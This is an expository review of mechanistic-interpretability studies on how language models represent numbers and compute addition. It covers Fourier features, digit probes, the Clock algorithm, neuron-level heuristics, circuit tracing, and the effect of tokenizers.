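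Interest in these features grew out of work on a much simpler task, modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. Each number was a single token. The trained network used five frequencies and added by combining rotations around the corresponding circles, a procedure now known as the Clock algorithm. Removing those five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95 percent slightly improved performance. The periods ranged from about 2.2 to 8.1 and were unrelated to decimal digits, which were not in the model's input.

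In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL, which has a single token for every number up to 520. They fine-tuned the model on sums of numbers up to 260, where it reached 99.7 percent accuracy, and then filtered waves out of its layers' contributions. Without the long-period waves from the MLP layers, accuracy fell to 35.9 percent, and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short-period waves from the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78.4 percent, and the errors were smaller than 6. So for 15 + 93, some components favour numbers close to 108, while others favour every even number or every number ending in 8.

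The same architecture trained on these sums from random weights reached 94.4 percent accuracy. It had no short-period spikes and often missed by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54 percent from scratch, but 100 percent when Zhou, Fu and colleagues gave it pretrained embeddings and kept them fixed. The useful features therefore came from pretraining on text rather than from training on sums of single-token numbers.

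### Digits and whole values

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, compared Llama 3 8B, whose tokenizer keeps 347 as one token, with Mistral 7B, whose tokenizer splits it into three. For each digit position, they trained a probe on 1,800 numbers to map the model's activations to one of ten points on a circle, then tested it on 200 other numbers. For numbers with several tokens, they used the activations at the last one. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit of a number right 91 percent of the time for Llama and 92 percent for Mistral. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20 percent.

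Llama's mistakes also looked like errors in individual digits. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of its errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the last. When the correct sum was 833, it was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834.

A probe for a number's whole value succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. But it had to place 2,000 numbers on a single circle, with neighbouring numbers only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for neighbouring digits. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) used a probe that combines waves of many periods. This probe recovered almost every value from the embeddings of most Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, including values it had not been trained on. The whole value was therefore available, but no single circle represented it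 precisely enough for a probe to recover it.

To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn. For the tens digit, this should change the answer to 325. Llama gave exactly the intended answer 10 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the digit, and came close in about half of the cases. A similar edit that treated the value as a point on a straight line worked less than 1 percent of the time. The digit circles clearly affect the output, but given the low success rate, Llama may also represent the number in other ways, or the information may have moved elsewhere before the edit.

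Models with the same tokens for numbers often end up with similar embeddings. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and found that their embeddings had the same 63 strongest frequencies. All eight have one token for each number from 0 to 999, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of a different tokenizer. OLMo 2 32B also has these tokens, but Kadlčík and colleagues found little sign of waves in its embeddings, even though it got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong.

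### A spike doesn't make the last digit readable

*Convergent Evolution*, by Mikhail Belkin and the team behind the GPT-2 experiments, reports these spikes in transformers, other kinds of language model, older word embeddings, and even a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. If people write round numbers more often than others, the counts rise every ten numbers, which would explain the spikes there. A spike in a model's embeddings might therefore show only that the model has learned which numbers are common.

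Fu and colleagues therefore added a stricter test: can a linear probe tell from an embedding what remains after dividing the number by *T*? For *T* = 10, this means reading the last digit. They score the probe with Cohen's κ, which is

(accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*),

so 0 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect for every *T*.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the gap between the two tests. Sort the *N* numbers into *T* classes by remainder, where *T* divides *N*. Let μ(*r*) be the average embedding of the class with remainder *r*, μ the average of all the embeddings, and Φ(*T*) the total power at the frequencies 1/*T*, 2/*T*, up to (*T* − 1)/*T*. The proof first shows that

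Φ(*T*) / *N* = (1/*T*) Σ ‖μ(*r*) − μ‖²,

with the sum over all *T* remainders. The power therefore measures how far apart the class averages are, but not how widely the members of each class scatter around their average. The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ(*T*) = 0, no linear probe can beat chance.
- For any *T* ≥ 2, any *C* > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ(*T*) > *C* for which no linear classifier is more than 1/*T* + ε accurate.

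The proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single entry, *e*(*n*) = *A*(*n* mod *T*) + *B*⌊*n*/*T*⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With *T* = 10 and *A* = 1, Φ(10) is the same whether *B* is 0.001 or 10, but a linear probe's accuracy on the last digit is very different. If *B* = 0.001, then 347 becomes 7.034 and 237 becomes 7.023. All numbers ending in 7 lie in a narrow band, so a probe can easily pick them out. If *B* = 10, then *e*(*n*) = *n*, and the numbers ending in 7 are spread along the whole line. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten intervals, so its accuracy on the numbers from 0 to 999 can't exceed 10.9 percent.

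The first part is slightly too strong as worded. If the numbers 0 to 5 have the values −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, the even and odd numbers have the same average, so Φ(2) = 0, but the rule "negative means even" is still right for four of the six. Equal averages do rule out a perfect linear separation. The second part is about power, which need not show up as a visible spike. When *e*(*n*) = *n*, for example, the power at period 10 is large, but no larger than at neighbouring frequencies.

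A trained network supplies the missing case. Fu and colleagues trained several models on the same 10 billion tokens of web text with Llama 3's tokenizer. One was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. These are the linear probe's scores, as κ in percent:

| Model | Odd or even (*T* = 2) | Last digit (*T* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | 95 | 78 |
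| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, with clear spikes, but the probe could not read the last digit because numbers with the same last digit were too scattered. Along the direction that best separated the digits, the ratio of variation between classes to variation within them was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. Residual connections, which let each layer add to the output of the one before, partly fixed this. The tokenizer was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences.

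### What ordinary text contributes

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer fixed and removed different kinds of information from its training. The probe's κ for the last digit fell as follows:

| Training condition | κ (percent) |
|---|---|
| Normal text | 85.4 |
| At most eight number tokens can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No two number tokens can interact | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
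| Numbers swapped for runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number drawn at random, with the usual frequencies | about 0 |

The spikes survived every change, including the last, so they require only the frequencies of the numbers. Reading the digit also requires context. The words around a number carry some information about its digits, as when a price ends in 99, and nearby numbers carry more. Separately, changing the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights) from Muon to AdamW lowered the transformer's score on normal text from 85.4 to 72.1 percent.

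The condition in which no two number tokens can interact is especially informative about the tokenizer because it also separates the chunks of longer numbers, so the model can't learn from how they fit together. The probe could still tell odd from even with a κ of 85.9 percent, so text alone must teach some of this structure, even when every number the model sees is effectively a single token.

Similar shapes appear for words that have no digits. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry is enough to arrange the months in a circle in word-embedding models. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the argument to other symmetries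 and used it to explain why some language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

Large pretrained models have the readable structure too. Fu and colleagues tested eight, from the smallest GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, using only numbers that are single tokens. For remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, κ was at least 98 percent in every model. For remainders after division by 7, it was near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84 percent. The structure also seems to help models learn addition, since a small model pretrained on normal text learned six-digit and nine-digit addition much faster than one pretrained with random numbers.

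### Addition that wraps around

The evidence that the tokenizer affects how a model represents numbers comes from models trained only on addition. Fu and colleagues trained these transformers, each with about 300 million parameters, from random weights. In one condition, the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into chunks of three digits. In the other, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token. The researchers used two optimizers and two random starting points for each condition.

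With the longer numbers, both optimizers produced the same spikes, and the probes read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With single-token numbers, the result depended on the optimizer and the starting point, and the probes stayed near chance. Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, one run suddenly learned to add unseen pairs after a long period of fitting only its training examples, while the other never did. The successful run is another example of a model that can add without readable remainders in its embeddings.

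Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what happens inside a chunk. As in any addition in base 1,000, each chunk of the answer is

*c*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + carry) mod 1000,

where *i* numbers the chunks from the right. Take 123,456 + 654,789 = 778,245:

1. The last chunks add up to 456 + 789 = 1245. The model has to write 245 and carry 1.
2. The first chunks add up to 123 + 654 + 1 = 778, which the model writes unchanged.

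In the last chunk, the model has to reduce a sum of 1245 to 245, just as the small network had to reduce 120 to 7 when adding modulo 113. Representing numbers on a circle suits this because a sum that passes the end continues from the beginning. These models also use the same vectors to look up input tokens and score output tokens, so training them to give the right answer directly changes the embeddings.

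In the training examples for single-token addition, such as 347 + 231 = 578, the sum is always below 1,000, so it never wraps around. The same examples would be correct for addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, so they give no reason to represent numbers on a circle of one size rather than the other, and a straight line would also work.

With left-cut chunks, the equation holds only for sums whose chunks line up, as these do. It also doesn't explain why the periods are 2, 5 and 10, because any wave that completes a whole number of cycles in 1,000 steps, such as seven, fits the wraparound. To see where the periods come from, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in other bases. The probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance.

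Their explanation relies on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, its last digit must be 7. A model working in base 10 can therefore find the last digit of a sum by solving two smaller problems, one modulo 2 and one modulo 5. In base 15, it can use 3 and 5. This doesn't work in base 16, because 16 is not a product of smaller numbers that have no common divisor greater than 1.

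This explanation fits the three results, but it must be incomplete. In base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is odd depends only on whether the two numbers are odd, so that smaller problem was still available. Networks also don't need such factors to learn waves, since 113 is prime. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained many networks on modular addition and found waves for moduli that were prime, powers of two such as 64 and 256, and other composite numbers. The modulus made little difference to what the networks learned, except that the number of frequencies grew slowly with it. The factors of the base may help determine which periods appear, but the wraparound alone is enough to make waves useful.

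### Is the tokenizer really the cause?

The two addition conditions differ in the variety of their training data as well as in their tokens. Only 500,500 ordered pairs of numbers have a sum below 1,000, and the single-token models saw each pair about a thousand times, so they could have memorised the answers. Numbers with up to nine digits form so many pairs that a model would rarely see the same one twice and couldn't memorise them all. The lack of variety might therefore explain why the single-token models learned no consistent structure.

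An additional experiment in *Convergent Evolution* removes this difference by using six-digit addition for both conditions. One tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit chunks, and the other gives most numbers a single token. Again, only the model with chunks learned the spikes and readable remainders. But the second tokenizer needs roughly a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each token appears far less often in training. The earlier comparison of bases 10, 100 and 1,000 suggests that this alone would slow learning.

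A cleaner test would keep the same thousand tokens and let single-token sums wrap around after 999, so that 456 + 789 = 245. Nanda and colleagues ran a small version of this test. All their numbers and answers were single tokens, yet the network learned to represent numbers on circles. So a model can learn Fourier features without splitting numbers into several tokens, even when it trains only on arithmetic. In ordinary decimal addition, the tokenizer matters because it determines whether the sum inside a token can overflow.

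For models trained on text, the tokenizer has a more basic effect on where the structure can be. A single-digit tokenizer gives the model only ten number embeddings, so there are no embeddings for 0 to 999 to analyse with a Fourier transform. The model has to assemble 347 from three token positions, and the digit probes on Mistral show that it does. Models with multi-digit tokens do similar work on longer numbers. Llama 3.2 1B's tokenizer splits 1234 into 123 and 4, so the embedding of the last token contains only the final digit. But Fu and colleagues could read the remainder after division by 1,000 with a κ of 88 percent by probing the last token's activations in the middle layers, using numbers up to 999,999. For a number like 1234, much of that information must have come from the earlier token.

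## What algorithms have been found in models that read a number as one token?

A model that has single tokens for 36, 59 and 95 computes 36 + 59 in one forward pass. It produces no intermediate text, so researchers have to look for the computation in its activations. They largely agree on where in the network the addition happens, but not on what kind of algorithm the model uses.

### Where the answer appears

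In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) applied activation patching to individual attention and MLP layers in four models with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They paired questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" with versions that differed only in their numbers.

The parts of GPT-J that mattered most were the first MLP layer at the two numbers and, at the last position, the attention layers from about 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around 20. This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the end of the prompt, where the late MLP layers compute the result.

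To check whether the late MLP layers represent the result of a calculation, Stolfo and colleagues swapped layer outputs between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The swap should change little if a layer represents only the result. The late MLP layers' share of the total MLP effect fell from 40.2 percent when the answers differed to 4.4 percent when they matched, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. The share was also low when GPT-J had to find a number in the prompt (8.7 percent) or recall a fact (4.2 percent), so these layers don't handle every prediction.

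Stolfo and colleagues used numbers from 1 to 300 because the tokenizer splits larger ones. The first LLaMA reads digits separately, which made it hard to compare the probabilities of longer answers, so they gave it only problems with one-digit answers.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in these late layers. Each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP layer responds to a particular pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response. The study covered the four basic arithmetic operations in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Both numbers and the answer had to be single tokens, which for Llama 3 8B means numbers below 1,000.

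Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron responds strongly to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the logits of those answers. Other neurons respond to remainders, to digit patterns, or to a property of one number, such as the first number being even. No single neuron determines the answer, but a combination can. For example, if one neuron raises the logits of results from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160, and a third those ending in 8, then 158 is the only answer that all three raise.

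Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, or 1.5 percent of each layer, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on these problems. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of these neurons to at least one type of rule. A match required an overlap of more than 60 percent between the prompts that activated the neuron most and the prompts the rule applied to.

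One test of whether the model uses the rules was to switch off all the neurons labeled with one rule. Accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. It fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more, and in Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the model's answers and that the labels partly describe when they do.

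It is less clear how completely the rules explain the answers. Before individual neurons were selected, the larger circuit of attention heads and MLP layers scored 0.96 out of 1. This score is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so a circuit can score close to 1 even when a wrong answer has the highest logit. The rules also explain errors only moderately well. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, and the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly weaker.

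Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. They add that a similar analysis might reach a different conclusion about models with single-digit tokens, because the methods people use depend on splitting a number into digits.

### Adding by turning a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from almost the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a range chosen so that every answer would be one token in all three models. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right, respectively.

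Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a number's representation with nine quantities. One is the number itself, which gives a position on a line. The other eight are Fourier features, the sine and cosine for each of four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the structure a generalized helix because a line combined with one circle forms a helix.

They propose that GPT-J adds in three steps:

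1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

The second step is the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in their small modular-addition network. For 36 + 59, the model would add the two angles on each circle and drop any full turns:

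| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

The circle with period 100 identifies the last two digits, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would give a wrong answer. Neighbouring numbers are much farther apart on the other circles. Suppose each circle gives every candidate answer a score equal to the cosine of its angular distance from the sum, and we add these scores with equal weight. Then 95 scores 4, while 94 scores only 1.12. The closest two-digit rival is 85, which scores 3.81 because it differs from 95 only on the largest circle. But 195 also scores 4, so only the line distinguishes it from 95.

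To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations at that number with the helical fit for the correct number. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not have this effect, so addition depends on something very close to the original helix. The helix fit less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so GPT-J probably represents numbers in other ways too.

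The evidence for the rotation itself is weaker. Adding two angles is not the same as adding two vectors. The cosine of the new angle, for example, is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

so the MLP layers have to multiply quantities or approximate the products. The early layers in this group respond mainly to the helices of the two numbers, and their outputs increasingly resemble the helix of the sum. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation in between. They also found that the helix of the sum had a smaller effect in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models. What they established is mostly the input and output of the crucial step, and several different calculations could connect them.

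### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, computes 36 + 59. They used a method introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers first train a more readable component to imitate the model's MLP layers. This component consists of features, each of which is active for a recognisable kind of input. The researchers then draw a graph of how the features influence each other and the output.

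The graph for this sum has two main paths. The first works with approximate sizes. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for a sum near 92. The second works with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates another for a sum ending in 5. Both paths then raise the logit of 95.

The rough path can be wrong by several units without changing the answer. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 91 and 99 would lead to the same choice, and no carry appears as a separate step.

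When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph showed none of these steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text and learned to calculate them by a separate process.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This experiment is better evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes a model that only approximates Claude.

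The answer 95 is a single output in the graph. Anthropic has not published this model's tokenizer, so it is unclear whether the year 1995 is also a single output or whether its last digit belongs to a separate token. The experiment shows that the feature can affect the last digit of a four-digit number, but it does not show that the same two paths can add four-digit numbers.

### Two layers to gather the numbers

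Later studies identified more precisely when the numbers reach the last position. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of Llama 3 8B they could disable before it stopped solving problems such as 42 + 20 − 15. The numbers ranged from 0 to 100 and the answers from 0 to 999.

For the early layers, the researchers replaced the activation at each position with an average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. In a problem with the numbers 42, 20 and 15, the average for 42 preserves what the model usually represents about 42 as the first number, but contains no information about the 20 and 15. The model could run its first 15 of 32 layers this way. After that, the last position needed to read from the other positions only in the 16th and 17th layers, and the remaining computation took place at the last position alone. For sums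 of three numbers, this reduced model solved 99.5 percent of the problems that the full model solved.

This is surprising because the model could have added the first two numbers at the position of the second, for example, and then added the third later. The reduced model can't do that, yet it performs almost as well. The full model may still work out part of the sum earlier. But cutting off the last position's access to the other tokens in the 16th layer alone caused large losses on every task, so the full model clearly relies on that access.

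The result is much weaker for Pythia and GPT-J than for Llama. Similar reduced versions of these models solved only 62.0 and 64.7 percent of the two-number additions that the full models solved, and they needed seven and eight layers to gather the numbers. Mamidanna and colleagues call the analysis's dependence on a "cooperative" tokenizer its biggest limitation. The method would need to be extended to handle Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into digits.

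In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found the same boundary with other tests. Switching off attention from the 17th layer onward ruined three-digit addition in Llama 3 8B, while switching it off from the 18th onward preserved at least 99.9 percent of the correct answers. After the 17th layer, copying the last position's activations from one sum into another always made the model give the first sum's answer.

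Yan then tried to change single digits of the answer at that position. To turn 423 into 453, for example, the intervention subtracts the vector for a tens digit of 2 and adds the vector for a tens digit of 5. Each vector points from the average activation for other digits to the average for the chosen digit. The edits worked when the vectors came from sums with the same hundreds digit, but mostly failed when they came from sums with a different one.

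The vectors for the ten possible tens digits kept nearly the same arrangement for each hundreds digit, but the whole arrangement was rotated. After Yan applied the right rotation, most of the edits worked again. Random rotations and rotations for the wrong hundreds digit did not help. This may partly explain why Levy and Geva's edits to Llama's digit circles, which made no such adjustment, usually missed their target. However, Levy and Geva changed a number in the question, while Yan changed the answer, so the two results may not be related.

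Yan's rotation relates the directions for one digit across different values of another, unlike the Clock algorithm's, which rotates a number's position on a circle to add to it. Yan used only sums from 200 to 999 and read exactly one token as the result, so the model never had to continue an answer past one token.

### The same sum in words and code

If Llama had a general procedure for addition, we might expect it to use the same components for "36 + 59 =" and for a story about cookies. Mamidanna and colleagues tested their reduced model on several forms of two-number addition. In this table, the last column gives the percentage of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also got right:

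| Form of the question | Full model correct (percent) | Retained by the reduced model (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Story about cookies | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| Python code | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The failures on stories and code could mean that Llama uses a different adder for them, or that it needs more of the network to work out which numbers to add. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They studied three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, chosen because their tokenizers have a single token for every number from 0 to 999.

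They ranked neurons by their effect separately for symbols, code and word problems, then selected those that ranked highly for all three. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough for nearly full performance in the 8B model's later layers. Performance fell rapidly when the shared neurons were disabled, but changed little when equally many random neurons were disabled. Unlike Mamidanna and colleagues, they left attention and the earlier layers intact. The two results are therefore compatible. The three forms share many late neurons but differ in how the model collects the information those neurons need.

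The same model can still solve a problem written in one form and fail when it is written in another. Llama 3 8B solved 75.4 percent of multiplication problems written in symbols and 96.9 percent of those written in code. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model got wrong as symbols but right as code or a story, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication.

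They conclude that such failures come mostly from the state of a shared circuit, not from the model using different circuits. But these neurons sit in the layers where the answer appears, so their activations in the successful run may already contain the answer. Copying them into the failed run could then correct the output even if that run had used a different procedure. The experiment shows that later parts of the network can use the same signals in each form, but not why the original run failed.

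The neurons' roles also varied somewhat. Naganna and colleagues assigned each neuron to one or more of the rule types proposed by Nikankin and colleagues. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons had exactly the same assignments across all three forms. For addition alone, the figure was 53.9 percent. Partial agreement was much higher, so many neurons probably have a stable main role without fitting one rule precisely.

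### One mechanism or several?

The heuristics and the Clock can describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activity follows a wave with period 10 and peaks when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would classify it as a component reading from the helix. A neuron whose wave has period 100 and peaks at a sum of 65 would be most active for sums from about 50 to 80, which looks like a rule about a range.

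Outside that range, activation would rise again near 165 if the wave description is right, but not if the simple range rule is. Testing the same neurons on a wider set of sums could show which description fits better. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to GPT-J's most important neurons, and the fitted versions achieved about 75 percent of the real neurons' performance. The waves account for a substantial part of the mechanism, but some neurons could still follow narrower rules.

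The two paths in Claude suggest a similar split, in which long waves and the line can supply the rough size and short waves can supply the last digit. Zhou, Fu and colleagues found much the same split when they filtered waves out of a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL.

The two accounts still differ in how the numbers combine. In the Clock account, the same operation takes 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 to the same point on the circle with period 10. In Claude, the feature for 6 + 9 responds to that particular pair, so a different feature has to handle 7 + 8, even though its sum also ends in 5. This is closer to a lookup table than to a rotation. A table could still produce the helix of the sum, and it might be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. But the studies examined different models, and neither tested this possibility.

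Nikankin and colleagues point out that a genuine algorithm should work for all inputs, and these models make mistakes. But a noisy Clock would also make mistakes, particularly by confusing numbers that lie close together on a circle, so errors alone can't settle whether the process counts as an algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

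### Beyond one token

A model may represent numbers in more than one way even when each number is a single token. GPT-J has a token for every number up to 361, but its activations jump sharply at 100 along their main direction of variation. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this to mean that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. They studied addition only with operands up to 99, so their results don't show that GPT-J adds 136 and 159 the same way it adds 36 and 59.

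The limit on answers restricts multiplication even more. Naganna and colleagues had only 2,520 usable problems, because most products of larger numbers exceed 999. Tokenization also affects which models researchers study. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) restricts its arithmetic experiments to Llama 3.1 8B, on the grounds that GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 split most two- and three-digit numbers. This is true of Qwen2.5, but GPT-2 has a single token for every number up to 520.

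To add longer numbers, a model with multi-digit tokens could reuse the same neurons for each pair of chunks, but it would also have to align the chunks and carry between them. None of the single-token experiments tests these steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a model with single-digit tokens, such as Gemma 2 9B, must use additional algorithms to put the digits together.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer digit by digit. At each digit, the carry from the right could be 0, 1 or 2. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, which are worth 1.4 and 0.11 hundreds. Their total is 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

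Qwen's activations changed smoothly with this total. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the total with some noise, which would explain why many wrong digits were off by one. When the total is close to a whole number, a small error changes the carry. The single-token experiments never require a carry to pass from one answer token to another, so they can't show whether a model that adds 36 and 59 correctly would also handle carries between tokens.

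## Do models that read numbers digit by digit compute differently?

Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers and found that the models computed less of a sum at the equals sign when they wrote single digits than when they wrote multi-digit tokens. Experiments on the language models Llama 3, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral mostly point to the same difference, although models with either kind of token struggle with the same kind of carry.

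### Neurons for each digit position

For *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that deal with one column of a sum. A neuron that helps add the units should respond similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, because the units column is 7 + 1 in all three. The researchers ran each model on 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers. They then gave every neuron a Fisher score for each digit position:

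*F* = Σ *n*(*c*) (μ(*c*) − μ)² / Σ *n*(*c*) σ²(*c*).

Here *c* is a pair of digits, such as 7 and 1, and both sums run over all pairs. *n*(*c*) is the number of prompts with that pair, μ(*c*) and σ²(*c*) are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those prompts, and μ is the mean over all prompts. The score is high if the activation differs a lot between pairs but varies little among prompts with the same pair. At a score of 1, the digit pair accounts for half of the variation.

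The sums had no carries, which leaves 55 possible pairs in the units column. With 1,000 prompts, a neuron unrelated to the units digit would still score about 0.06 by chance. The researchers tried seven thresholds from 0.4 to 1 and defined the circuit for that position as the neurons above the threshold, so these circuits contain no attention heads.

The three circuits are also very large, together including about 60 percent of the neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5 percent. The difference may arise partly because the two studies count different things as neurons. The group that found the three circuits later reported that 3,584 neurons were available in each layer of Gemma 2 9B, which is the length of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Their neurons therefore appear to be single entries of that vector, while each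 neuron in the study by Nikankin and colleagues contributes a whole vector.

The two accounts may still be compatible. Among the highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3 8B, one in the units circuit responded to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responded to results from 900 to 999. Rules like these could be parts of a digit circuit, but the researchers inspected only a small selection of neurons by eye.

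### Swapping one digit of the answer

To test whether the units circuit controls the units digit, the researchers used activation patching. In their illustration, the model runs on 347 + 231, whose answer is 578. At the equals sign, they replace the activations of the units neurons with those from a run on 261 + 512, whose answer is 773. The model then answers 573, which has the first two digits of 578 and the last digit of 773.

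The test itself used 200 pairs of problems for each operation. The two problems in a pair shared one number and differed in every digit of the other. The table shows how often the swap produced exactly the intended answer, in percent, when the second number differed:

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
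| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

All three models have multi-digit tokens, so the tokenizer did not separate the digits for them. The rates are for the threshold that worked best for each circuit, so they are somewhat optimistic.

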